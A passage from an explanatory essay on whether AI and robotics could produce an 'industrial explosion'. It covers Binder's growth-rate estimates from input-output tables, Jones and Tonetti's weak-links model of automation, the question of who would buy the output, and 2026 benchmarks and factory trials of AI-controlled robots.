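So the result isn't specific to American data. It still varies widely between countries that buy similar machines. Some of this variation may come from how statisticians value old buildings and equipment, since the British and Irish figures show that a data problem can easily double the result.

Germany and Japan, which are famous for manufacturing, both have below-average maximum growth rates. The rate measures how little capital an industry ties up for each unit it makes, not how advanced the industry is, and advanced factories often tie up a lot. Binder could not find reliable data for China but expects a somewhat faster rate there, because Chinese industry uses more labour and less machinery.

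### Time spent building

So far we have assumed that every machine starts work as soon as it is made. But a factory can take years to build, and the steel in its frame produces nothing until it opens. In an economy that doubles every year, that delay means a large loss of output.

Suppose an economy could grow at a rate a if there were no delays, but each new machine takes L years to start work. Today's new machines then come from the smaller economy that existed L years ago, and the growth rate solves

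g = a × e^(−gL)

In the two-industry economy without wear, a is 0.5. A six-month delay lowers growth from 0.5 to 0.41 and lengthens the doubling time from 1.4 years to 1.7. Delays reduce growth more in faster-growing economies. With a one-year delay, an economy with a = 2 would grow at 0.85, and doubling a to 4 would raise growth only to 1.20.

Binder allows an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The wait is about half the construction time, because builders install some materials on the first day and others on the last. Six months therefore means a one-year project, which is quick for a factory today. But Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could cut construction to three to six months, so his allowance is cautious by his own estimate.

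He also doubles the capital that mines and wells need, to allow for poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels. Each row of the next table includes the adjustments in the rows above it.

| Adjustment | Emergency: growth rate | Emergency: doubling time | 168 hours a week: growth rate | 168 hours a week: doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months | 1.38 | 6 months |
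| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months | 1.26 | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.20 | 7 months |
| Building and delivery time | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.95 | 9 months |
| Some output consumed | 0.32 | 26 months | 0.57 | 15 months |

### How much people would consume

Consumption affects growth more than any other adjustment in the table. In the two-industry economy with wear, 128 of the 160 new machines add to the stock each year. If people took 64 of those 128 for their own use, growth would halve from 0.4 to 0.2, and the doubling time would rise from 1.7 to 3.5 years.

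To estimate how much people would take, *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a standard model named after the economist Frank Ramsey. A planner weighs consumption now against greater consumption later, and chooses a growth rate of

g = (r − ρ) / η

where r is the maximum growth rate. The discount rate ρ measures how much less the planner cares about consumption a year from now. It could be high if people feared that a war or some other disaster would destroy what they had built. The other term, η, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If η is high, a planner who expects everyone to be far richer in a few years sees little point in making them go without today.

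When ρ is small, the planner reinvests about 1/η of what remains after wear. In a 2018 survey of more than 200 economists by Drupp and colleagues, the most common answer for the right value of η was 1, which implies reinvesting nearly everything. The average was 1.35, which implies reinvesting about three-quarters. The last row of the table, where people reinvest a little over half, fits an η of 1.5 and a discount rate of 10% a year.

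No such planner exists, and Binder expects competition to push reinvestment higher. Suppose two countries start out equal and could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first produces twice as much as the second after two years. Companies competing for market share would face the same pressure to reinvest.

A reader of the series asked who would buy all these goods, since production today ultimately serves human customers and nobody needs a new car every other day. Others replied that the owners of an automated economy might spend without limit on an arms race, or on remaking the world to suit a religion or ideology. The first reader thought these were rather special scenarios and not the natural extension of today's economy, which seems fair. The calculation shows what an economy could do if its owners wanted growth, and people who felt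 they had enough could stop. But they would have to feel that way very early to prevent the first few doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

An economy that reinvests half its output can also double the goods it supplies to people as often as it doubles its factories. Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months for this case. Halving the fully adjusted rates in the table gives doubling times of about 28 months at the emergency level and 18 months at 168 hours a week, so Binder's figure is near the fast end of that range.

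Binder doesn't publish a case that combines tenfold costs with all the other adjustments. Scaling his figures down in proportion suggests a growth rate of around 0.35 at the emergency level if the owners reinvest everything. With the consumption in the table, the rate would be about half that, and the economy would double roughly every four years. That is well short of an industrial explosion as most of these writers define it, though five or six times as fast as the world economy grows now.

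### Methods better suited to cheap labour

The production methods of 2017 would be poorly suited to a robot economy, because firms adopted them when workers were expensive, borrowing was cheap and every workplace had to accommodate the human body. In a later part of the series, Binder estimates how fast the economy could grow if it abandoned practices suited to those conditions but still used only methods that exist or once existed. He finds a maximum growth rate of between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

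The new estimate starts from a rate of 0.68, or a doubling time of 12 months. It uses the emergency level and leaves out the more expensive mining and fuel. It also gives each industry its own optimistic delays. Binder removes all the time that firms now spend on permits and paperwork, and assumes that every project goes as fast as the fastest on record. Some delays remain for physical reasons, such as the time concrete takes to harden.

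The change Binder trusts most is removing everything that serves only human workers. A mining company, for example, buys lunches, runs a payroll department and rents offices for its managers. Its trucks have cabs, and its buildings have toilets and locker rooms. Binder removed such items from every row of the tables and cut the cost of vehicles and industrial buildings by 10%. The biggest saving is on offices and shops. Together, these cuts raise growth from 0.68 to 0.88 a year and shorten the doubling time to about nine and a half months.

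Binder estimates that AI could raise output by around 12% by supplying things such as good management and research, whereas Davidson and Hadshar suppose that better-run firms would triple it. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant that outperforms 90% of the others gets roughly 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Much of that lead comes from location, pricing or measurement errors, and Binder credits about a third of it to things AI could supply. He also assumes that half of the 12% gain only saves labour, which would already be cheap.

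Machines and buildings could also be flimsier. At an interest rate of 5%, it makes sense to buy a machine that lasts 30 years. In an economy that doubles every year, output would grow a billionfold over those 30 years, and the machine would be a negligible part of the capital stock for most of its life. It would be better to build something cheaper and replace it sooner. In the two-industry economy, suppose lighter construction cut the capital needed per unit of output by a fifth but raised the share of capital that wears out each year from 10% to 15%. Growth would rise from 0.4 to 0.475.

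It is hard to say how much engineers could save by designing for shorter lifespans, since some parts, such as a building's foundation, must carry the same load however soon the building will be demolished. Binder thinks a 10% saving across the board is probably conservative. For a more ambitious case, he had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, estimate how much cheaper each kind of equipment could get. Those estimates aren't based on data from actual redesigns, and Binder isn't sure that engineers could achieve them. He dismisses a third version, which uses the most profitable lifespan with no engineering limits, as probably very unrealistic.

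Firms could also use more labour and less machinery. Binder estimates that robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of the worker's current wage, so adding labour would often be cheaper than buying equipment to save it. In the model, half of all industries cut the machinery they need for each unit of output by more than half. Binder warns against taking these numbers too seriously, because economists have measured how firms respond to small changes in wages and he applies their results to a fall of more than 90%. The gain also depends on cheap robots. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as he assumes, they would do the job for roughly 80% of the current wage, and firms would have much less reason to switch.

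Together, the four changes bring the growth rate to 1.28, or a doubling every six and a half months. With Claude's more ambitious estimates for equipment, the rate reaches 1.41.

### Recipes from 1947

Binder finds that the maximum growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947, even though American industry has become far more productive. Much of the progress in manufacturing consisted of replacing workers with machines. In Binder's example, a 1947 steel mill employs fifty people where a modern one employs five. The old mill needs more labour but less capital for each tonne of steel, so it is the better one to copy once labour is cheap.

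An economy of robots could use the best method from each period. Binder imagines the American economies of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 as islands that trade with one another. Only the 2017 island can make robots and computer chips, which it ships to the rest. The islands can also trade aluminium or electricity, which have changed little, but each must supply its own accountancy and buildings, which have changed too much. Binder then calculates which combination of islands grows fastest. An island that makes aluminium the 1972 way must also use 1972 construction and 1972 law firms, so the model can't pick the best piece of every process.

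Binder found 97 of the 398 industries comparable with at least some of the earlier tables. For some, he can compare physical quantities such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours. For others, the product has changed somewhat, and for many kinds of machinery he can compare only sales adjusted for inflation. If the islands trade only the most comparable goods, and Binder also removes what exists for human workers, the growth rate is 1.12, a doubling every seven and a half months. Including all the comparable goods, along with better management and shorter-lived equipment, raises the rate to between 1.69 and 1.84, a doubling every four and a half to five months.

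The steps that Binder trusts most therefore reduce the doubling time to seven or eight months, and getting it close to four months also requires all the steps he doubts. The old data also have problems: the 1947 capital figures are based on the mix of equipment in 1963, and Binder assumes that factories in every period had the same spare capacity as modern ones. Some of the extra capital that industry has acquired since 1947 presumably provided cleaner air, safer plants and better steel as well as saving labour, and an economy that went back to the old mills would lose some of those benefits.

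At the faster rates, other problems could also slow growth and the economy could still double about once a year. Binder has not recalculated the effect of poorer ores for the new mix of methods. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, consumption would lower a maximum growth rate of 1.28 to 0.79, and the economy would double every ten and a half months instead of every six and a half. That is close to the original estimate of yearly doubling, but it allows for people consuming about two-fifths of the output left after replacing worn-out equipment.

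### What the tables leave out

Binder's original estimate is the fastest that an economy could grow with the methods of 2017. Better methods would raise this maximum, so the estimate is also a lower bound, which Binder calls conservative.

The tables may not show a shortage within an industry. For example, the factories that make the most advanced chips depend on a few extremely complex machines. A reader of the series thought that doubling production of these chips every year might be the hardest part of the expansion. Binder replied that chips would be only a small part of the capital, so the economy could compensate for long delays by building more chip factories at once. The reader doubted that money could expand such a complex industry so quickly. Binder conceded that he might be missing a bottleneck inside a larger category. The model can't settle this because it assumes that doubling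 the inputs always doubles the output.

It also leaves out law and politics. Binder argues that regulation would slow an industrial explosion but could not easily stop it, because a state that banned the robots would fall behind its neighbours economically. He also considers the time that firms need to adopt new technology a minor matter, since a few years' delay is small compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

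That works for a one-time delay, but slow permits hold up every new factory in every doubling. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, raising the average wait for buildings from six months to two years cuts the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.49 at the emergency level, before accounting for equipment delays or costlier mining. Output would then double every 17 months instead of every 12, for as long as permits stayed slow. Competition between countries might weaken permit rules, but that is a political judgement, which input-output tables cannot test.

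Vasco Grilo, who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder in September 2026, thinks the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This is a reasonable reading. Binder's calculation makes it hard to argue that factories take too long to build other factories, because output doubles within a few years even in his slower cases. But the result depends on machines being able to do the work. People could go on working as doctors, lawyers and babysitters with little effect on the growth rate, which depends mainly on mining, manufacturing, construction and utilities. Binder models those physical industries as having no human workers, though, and has to argue separately that a few remaining human tasks would not hold back the rest.

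## The view that unautomated work would keep growth slow

Binder's calculation starts from mines, factories and building sites that employ nobody. Many economists think the economy will take decades to get close to that point, and that the work still done by people will hold back the rest of the economy until then. One of them, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, as he writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. But he argues in a working paper of the same title that growth can't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the tasks that limit output.

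History gives this view some support. American income per person has grown steadily at about 2% a year through the arrival of electric light, engines, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that someone who had known this in 1970 might well have predicted an unrecognisable economy, but growth stayed at 2%. Perhaps each of these inventions only kept growth from slowing, and AI will do the same for a while.

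Automating part of a job can also leave the worker in demand. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists today than there were then, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

### Why the slowest task matters most

Weak links are tasks that stay slow and so limit output. The idea draws partly on the space shuttle Challenger disaster of 1986, when the shuttle exploded because rubber seals called O-rings had turned brittle in the cold. The economist Michael Kremer built a model of production on the same principle in 1993.

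How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how readily buyers switch between two things when their relative price changes. If one becomes 1% cheaper relative to the other, its use rises by σ% relative to the other. The elasticity is high for coal and gas, because a power company can burn either, and close to zero for roofs and floors, because a builder can't make up for a missing roof with extra floors.

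The usual formula for this is the constant-elasticity production function. For two equally important tasks, X and Z, output is

Y = (½X^((σ−1)/σ) + ½Z^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose an economy starts with one unit of each task and one unit of output. AI then multiplies the amount of X, while Z stays the same. The table gives the resulting output.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times as much X | 100 times as much X | Unlimited X |
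|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (X can replace Z) | 5.5 | 50.5 | Unlimited |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 1 or more, unlimited amounts of one task are enough for unlimited output. When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling, and at 0.3 the economy has almost reached it once the amount of that task has grown tenfold. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions (σ = 0), increasing one task alone adds no output.

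The March 2026 draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper on weak links sets σ at 0.3. Most studies of how easily machines replace workers across a whole economy find values between 0.3 and 0.7. The value for individual tasks should be lower, because firms facing high wages can also automate more tasks, and the studies count that as substitution too. A later version of the paper apparently uses 0.2, according to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones by the blogger Bayesian Investor.

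The same formula gives the benefit of making some tasks free and unlimited. If those tasks now account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of the US economy, so with σ at 0.3, unlimited free software would raise output by only 0.9%. Office and other cognitive work accounts for about a third, and unlimited amounts of it would raise output by about 19%. The second result is very sensitive to σ. With σ at 0.5 the gain would be 50%, and at 0.75 output would more than triple. Economists have estimated σ from fairly small price changes, and nobody knows whether it would stay the same if cognitive work became almost free.

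Computers provide a rough test. If σ is below 1, something that becomes much cheaper should take a smaller share of spending even as people use more of it. Information technology's share of US business income rose from about 3.7% at the start of the late-1990s boom to 4.3% at its peak, and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computers are now used almost everywhere. Jones and Tonetti take this as evidence for weak links, and it does count against a high σ. But if σ were 0.3 and computers had kept doing the same tasks, the share should have fallen almost to zero as computing power grew by a factor of millions. It stayed near 3% because people kept finding new tasks for computers.

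### How automation has raised productivity since 1950

Jones and Tonetti use this framework to work out how much of past growth came from automation. In their model, either a worker or a machine can do any task, and a firm uses whichever is cheaper. A firm switches to a machine just when the two cost the same, so the benefit comes only afterwards, as the machine keeps improving and the worker mostly doesn't. For example, a college graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays today than in 1950.

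They measure growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that extra workers and extra capital can't explain. It breaks down into two parts:

productivity growth = b + s(m − h)

Here m is how fast machines improve at the tasks they do, h is how fast people improve at theirs, and s is the share of income that goes to capital. The baseline b is h plus any gains unrelated to tasks. In American private business, productivity grew 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023, and s averaged 0.35. Jones and Tonetti estimate that b was at most −0.1% a year, so machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the five industries they also studied, the gap ranged from 3.2 points in agriculture to 9.5 in computers.

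The estimate of b starts with the productivity growth attributed to labour in the data, which was 2.3% a year. Some of this growth occurred because machines took over tasks and workers crowded into the remaining ones, so each had more people doing it. If machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, this crowding accounts for 2.4 percentage points of growth (1.7 / 0.7), slightly more than the full 2.3.

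The 1.7% comes from ChatGPT, whose Deep Research tool Jones and Tonetti used to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each task in each decade. By these estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If the true rate of automation were half as high, the gap between machines and people would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the main finding would nearly disappear for the economy as a whole. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti described the use of ChatGPT as the key "weak link" in their results. They put the gap at 5 points or more in that draft and at 3 in the March draft.

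They then ask what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but the machines they already used had kept improving at the same speed. Those machines would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero by 2023, rather than the actual 42%. Productivity growth would have been about 1 percentage point lower, a reduction of 87%. With σ at 0.1, the reduction is 57%.

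The 87% figure also supports the case for an explosion. It implies that growth has depended on how quickly machines spread to new tasks, so a technology that could spread to nearly all tasks within a few years would have no precedent in the data.

### The path to 2040 and 2060

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti assume that part of each year's output funds research. Research improves the machines, which then take over more tasks, including some in research itself. This feedback makes growth speed up, but slowly.

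If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In the January draft, income is 4% above its old trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. The gain by 2060 is 13% in the March draft and 15% in Jones's slides from 1 May 2026. In all three versions, the gain by 2040 is at most 4%.

In the other scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. In the May slides, growth then reaches 13% a year, which Bayesian Investor dates to 2040. That rate doubles income every five or six years and exceeds the 10% that Moll and Imas consider extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. In the March draft, income in this scenario becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. Jones and Tonetti regard the two scenarios as extremes and expect a mixture.

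Whether growth eventually explodes in their model depends on a single number, which is roughly

Φ ≈ (h + x / (1 − σ)) / g

where x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year and g is the current growth rate of output. Above 1, growth explodes even if the population stays the same. With h at 0.5%, x at 1.7% and g at 3%, Φ is about 1. With x at 4%, as in the computer industry, it is about 2. The more exact figure for the historical scenario is 0.95, which implies that growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, though the economy approaches that rate very slowly. If Φ were 0.90, growth would settle at 9% instead. A small error in ChatGPT's estimate of x could therefore decide whether the model's distant future contains an explosion.

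Long-run growth also depends on whether machines ever take over the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti try three assumptions: that machines eventually do everything, that people always keep about 3% of tasks, and that the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If people keep some tasks forever, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In the historical scenario, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years, so past data can't show which assumption is right.

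### If one task in twenty stays human

The estimate that free cognitive work would raise output by only 19% assumes that nothing else changes, so everyone who used to do that work stays idle. Jones and Tonetti assume that half of all workers do cognitive work. If those workers all moved into physical jobs, the number of people doing physical work would double, and output would rise by 48% under the same formula. If the economy also doubled its stock of machines and buildings, output would rise to 2.4 times its original level.

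The effect is larger when machines take over more tasks. Suppose people divide their time equally among 20 tasks, and machines then take over 19 of them and can do them without limit. If the displaced workers do nothing, output rises 3.6-fold with σ at 0.3, but does not rise if the tasks must be done in fixed proportions. If they all move to the remaining task, it has 20 times as many workers, and output rises 72-fold with σ at 0.3 and 20-fold with fixed proportions.

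A twentyfold expansion takes a little over four doublings, so if production could double every year, the remaining human work would not start to limit it until the fifth year. If machines reduced the human share to one task in a hundred by then, the limit would rise to a hundredfold expansion, or between six and seven doublings.

This is a good answer to the claim that any remaining human work prevents rapid growth, but it assumes that the workers can learn the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already doing them. If they were half as good, the expansion would be about tenfold. If the last task were something like surgery, most of them could not learn it in time to matter. By the estimates above, the human share of tasks in American business fell from 67% to 19% between 1950 and 2023, so the share of workers on each remaining task rose about 3.5-fold, on average, over 73 years.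 Much of that change could happen as older workers retired and younger ones trained for different jobs. A twentyfold shift within a few years would require most people to change occupation in mid-career.

Fixed proportions, however, are a cautious assumption. They mean that twenty times the output needs twenty times as much of the human task. Firms would have strong reasons to avoid that, because the human task would be the most expensive part of everything they made. For example, Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep the job of rewiring renovated buildings for decades, but a company building new factories could have robots install wiring in standard panels and never need that skill. Jones and Tonetti's model allows for new methods like this, but in the historical scenario they arrive at roughly the same pace as in the past.

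The other jobs on their list are comforting a confused dementia patient at night, running a kindergarten, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Most of these have little to do with making steel or robots. The model treats the economy's output as a single product, so a shortage of kindergarten teachers holds back all output. In Binder's calculation, however, people could keep such jobs with little effect on mines and factories.

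### Whether full automation comes, and what would follow

The best-known low estimate, which predates Jones and Tonetti's, came from the economist Daron Acemoglu. In 2024 he suggested that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and got 0.7 points a year. Over ten years, AI would raise productivity by about 1% on the first estimate and 7% on the second. Both are forecasts of gradual adoption, not of what would happen if machines could do all the work.

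Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments about that larger question in 2023. They found explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but did not think anyone should be highly confident of it. Jones and Tonetti place this review, Davidson's 2021 report and several similar works among studies that highlight theoretical possibilities. The criticism is fair, as is Grilo's similar point about Binder, because these models don't estimate how likely full automation is. Jones and Tonetti improve on them by using historical data, but they too choose the share of tasks that people keep forever, to illustrate different outcomes.

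More recently, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) studied how much automation an explosion would need. Their paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, models research in several sectors, where discoveries in one make research in the others more productive. Ideas get harder to find as research goes on, which slows growth, but better technology helps researchers and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes superexponential if these two feedback loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

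This result differs from Trammell and Korinek's earlier finding that automating research might not be enough by itself, because here some automation elsewhere and the extra money for research add to the effect. Growth can't actually reach infinity, so the model must break down at some point, and a simple simulation is weak evidence for a date. With weak links, the result from Davidson and colleagues holds if the automation of tasks "advances sufficiently fast". Jones and Tonetti would probably agree, since growth also explodes in their model once the last weak links are gone, but they differ over how soon that might happen.

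The blogger Bayesian Investor thinks this explains nearly the whole disagreement. On this view, σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. The blogger expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's historical scenario implies that such robots won't arrive until the 2040s or later. Their data end between 2017 and 2023, so they barely reflect recent AI. But the blogger's evidence is mostly about computer-based tasks, and the 2030 forecast requires the same progress in physical tasks.

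People also disagree about what capable AI would do to the economy. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between the two camps largely to how seriously economists take weak links. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, found that the expert forecasts it analysed differed mainly because the experts disagreed about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would progress. This finding seems to contradict Bayesian Investor, and it also counts against Binder's claim that people who forecast slow growth are really forecasting that full automation won't happen.

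The contradiction may be smaller than it looks, because AI can be highly capable without taking over every job. Two economists could agree on what AI will be able to do in 2035 and still disagree about how many electricians will be working that year. Once mines, factories and building sites ran without people, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between human and machine tasks would no longer limit them. Any remaining dispute would be about energy, materials, building time, politics or demand.

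### Who would buy the output

The demand objection is that if machines replaced everyone and wages collapsed, factories might double their output but have no customers, because most people pay for what they buy out of their wages. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would sharply reduce workers' share of income, though wages themselves might rise or fall.

This objection is hard to combine with the one about weak links. As everything else becomes plentiful, tasks that only people can do become relatively scarce, so the people who do them earn more. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if people keep a few essential tasks forever, workers end up with nearly all the income and can afford to buy much of what the economy produces. Wages could collapse because machines do everything, or growth could slow because people are still essential, but both can't fully happen at once. Both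 could happen partially during the transition, when some workers, such as displaced accountants, might have no income while electricians have more work than they can do.

If workers lost their income, owners, suppliers or governments would receive it instead, because the money from each sale of steel or electricity goes to someone. In an economy that reinvested everything, households would buy nothing, and the firms that make robots and factories would buy the steel.

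Even so, a company builds a steelworks because it expects to sell the steel, and the firms that buy the steel must expect sales too. If nobody expected households or governments to want more goods eventually, investment could stop well before factories reached any physical limit. A government could create customers by taxing the factories' owners and giving the money to households. Jones notes that rich countries already redistribute a good deal, and that a world transformed by AI would have far more to share, although the transition might be hard. If output rose tenfold and a tenth of it went to households through taxes, households would receive as much as the entire economy produces today.

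## Whether AI can do physical work

All forecasts of an industrial explosion depend on machines taking over manual work. As of late 2026, robots can weld car bodies and move boxes around warehouses, but they can't do most of what an electrician or maintenance fitter does.

### Why control may be the missing part

Binder argues that the machines themselves have been good enough for decades. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance at great expense. Machines could do far more when a person controlled them. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and they have built underwater structures with remote-controlled submersibles. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable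 and no sense of touch.

These examples show that simple hardware can do skilled work under a good controller, but not that it can do so quickly. Binder acknowledges that remote control was worthwhile only when a person could not be present, which suggests that a person on site usually did the job better or more cheaply. Replacing the operator with AI would save a wage but leave the machine as clumsy as before.

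Recent experience mostly supports Binder. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* attributes most of the recent progress in robots to better AI rather than better hardware. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model used robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. After the experimenters gave it software for adjusting the arms' speed and sending several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10 attempts, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. The AI model was the same in both cases.

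Binder also argues that AGI, defined as AI that can do every remote job, could operate machinery well enough, because some of those jobs require real-time control and spatial reasoning. This is close to true by definition, since flying a drone is already a remote job. But an AI could replace most programmers and accountants without meeting that definition.

### Language models at the controls

Today's language models are much better at writing software than at moving a robot. On 25 November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, published results for nine models controlling a simulated Unitree G1, a small humanoid robot. Each model wrote code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model practised ten household and industrial tasks five times each, and could keep only its own notes and code. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task,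 with different rooms and lighting. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts.

Most of those successes came from tasks that need little grasping. Laurente-Ticong reports that all nine models got full marks for walking around a warehouse, and that Astra also got full marks for the toy piano, the abacus and the conveyor belt. If Astra completed every attempt at those four tasks, it completed only 21 of 60 at the other six. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models together put five dishes in the rack. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms instead of gripping it.

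A simulation of short tasks can't show how long a real robot would run before something broke. It is also a poor guide to how robots would perform on building sites, where the ground is rough and the layout changes daily.

Robots' Last Exam, published three days later, tested AI models on whole jobs, such as preparing a drink in a café. According to Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5 of 16 jobs when it could move a pair of grippers and a camera freely through the scene. When the models had to control a simulated two-armed robot, none of the nine completed a job. Fable did complete 46 of 80 steps when the testers split the jobs into steps and set up each one in advance. At that rate, a job with five such steps would succeed about one time in sixteen.

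Anthropic similarly found in July 2026 that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained for movement. Researchers disagree about whether this division of labour will last. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* quotes one who thinks a single large model could do both reasoning and movement. Another points out that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes. It pauses for seconds between movements and is far too big to run on board a robot.

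### From a demonstration to a working shift

Robots do better with AI trained specifically for movement. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial of its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them in trays in the order needed for each car. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). Apptronik's chief executive said that a few weeks of extra training had greatly improved the model, and that it lost very little performance when moved to the factory.

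This was useful work in a real factory, but it was a single task, and DeepMind calls it a pilot. A success rate of 96% means one failure in every 25 attempts. Humanoid.guide's *Field notes · Day one* (2026) describes another trial, in which a robot moved a rubber part every 12 seconds, or 300 times an hour. At that pace, a robot with a 96% success rate would fail 12 times an hour. It could correct some failures itself, but a person would have to stay nearby for the rest. At 99.9%, it would fail about once every three hours, and one person could watch many robots.

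Some warehouse robots already work at that level. Drawing on interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, put the reliability of the best ones above 99% and possibly at 99.9%. Warehouses suit robots because companies can design the layout around the machines. The review found that most other demonstrations used robots trained for one task in one setting, with no evidence that they could handle new objects or places. Construction robots still mostly do single steps such as bricklaying or demolition, which is a serious gap for Binder's economy because it devotes about a fifth of its output to construction.

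Speed is less of an obstacle, because robots can work longer hours than people. Rivière and Denain found that robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. A robot working at a quarter of human speed for 20 hours a day would do five hours of human work. That is less than one worker's shift, whereas in Davidson and Hadshar's payback estimate, each robot does the work of six people.

Robot hands are still unreliable. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that in July 2026 DeepMind's previous model, using five-fingered hands, screwed in a light bulb in 36% of attempts and tied a rubbish bag in 44%. The November model raised success rates by 30% to 100%, depending on the task, but even a doubling would bring the light bulb rate only to 72%.

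Roboticists used to think that many such tasks required a sense of touch. Benjie Holson, who designed a set of household challenges for robots, expected that turning a key or spreading peanut butter would need force sensors. Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone, by training on more demonstrations, Holson told Scientific American (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*). But they succeeded only about half the time across the challenges, so touch may still matter for reliability. DeepMind trained its new model partly on 5,000 hours of data on handling objects, which included touch, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026).

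Training data are also scarce, because someone usually has to steer a robot through a task to record it, often hundreds of times. The carmaker Renault and its partner Wandercraft told a Stuttgart conference in September 2026 that each industrial skill took them six months. If every factory task took that long to teach, automation would be slow even with plenty of robots. But that time could fall a lot. Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours of data for most of Holson's challenges, and DeepMind now uses a language model to turn one filmed scene into thousands of simulated attempts.

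The robots also have to run for long periods. At the same conference, two companies reported that their humanoids' motors overheated after two to three hours. Siemens said prototypes ran for two to four hours at a time, while factories needed 8 to 12 hours, shift after shift. More careful control might reduce the heat a little, but the problem is mainly the hardware, which counts against Binder's view.

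Robots also break in ways that are hard to predict. Some of Agility Robotics' older machines occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had slowly bent out of position, according to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*. Finding such a fault means taking apart an unfamiliar machine and reaching into tight spaces. The closest tasks that Rivière and Denain assessed were connecting cables inside a computer case, which no robot had attempted in full, and assembling flat-pack furniture, which robots had done only in part. People might therefore keep repairing robots for some time. If one technician could look after 20 robots, maintenance would be the kind of remaining human task that the previous section described, and it would not limit output until the robot workforce had grown a great deal.

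### Why most of the machines need not be humanoid

Overheating legs and unreliable fingers matter less if robots don't need legs or fingers. An arm bolted to the floor can use heavy motors and draw power from the wall. Binder points out that factory jobs demand dexterity today because engineers designed them for workers with hands. A robot doesn't need to grip a drill and squeeze its trigger if the drill is mounted on its arm. Binder expects an automated economy to rely mostly on factory arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and manipulators on wheeled or tracked bases.

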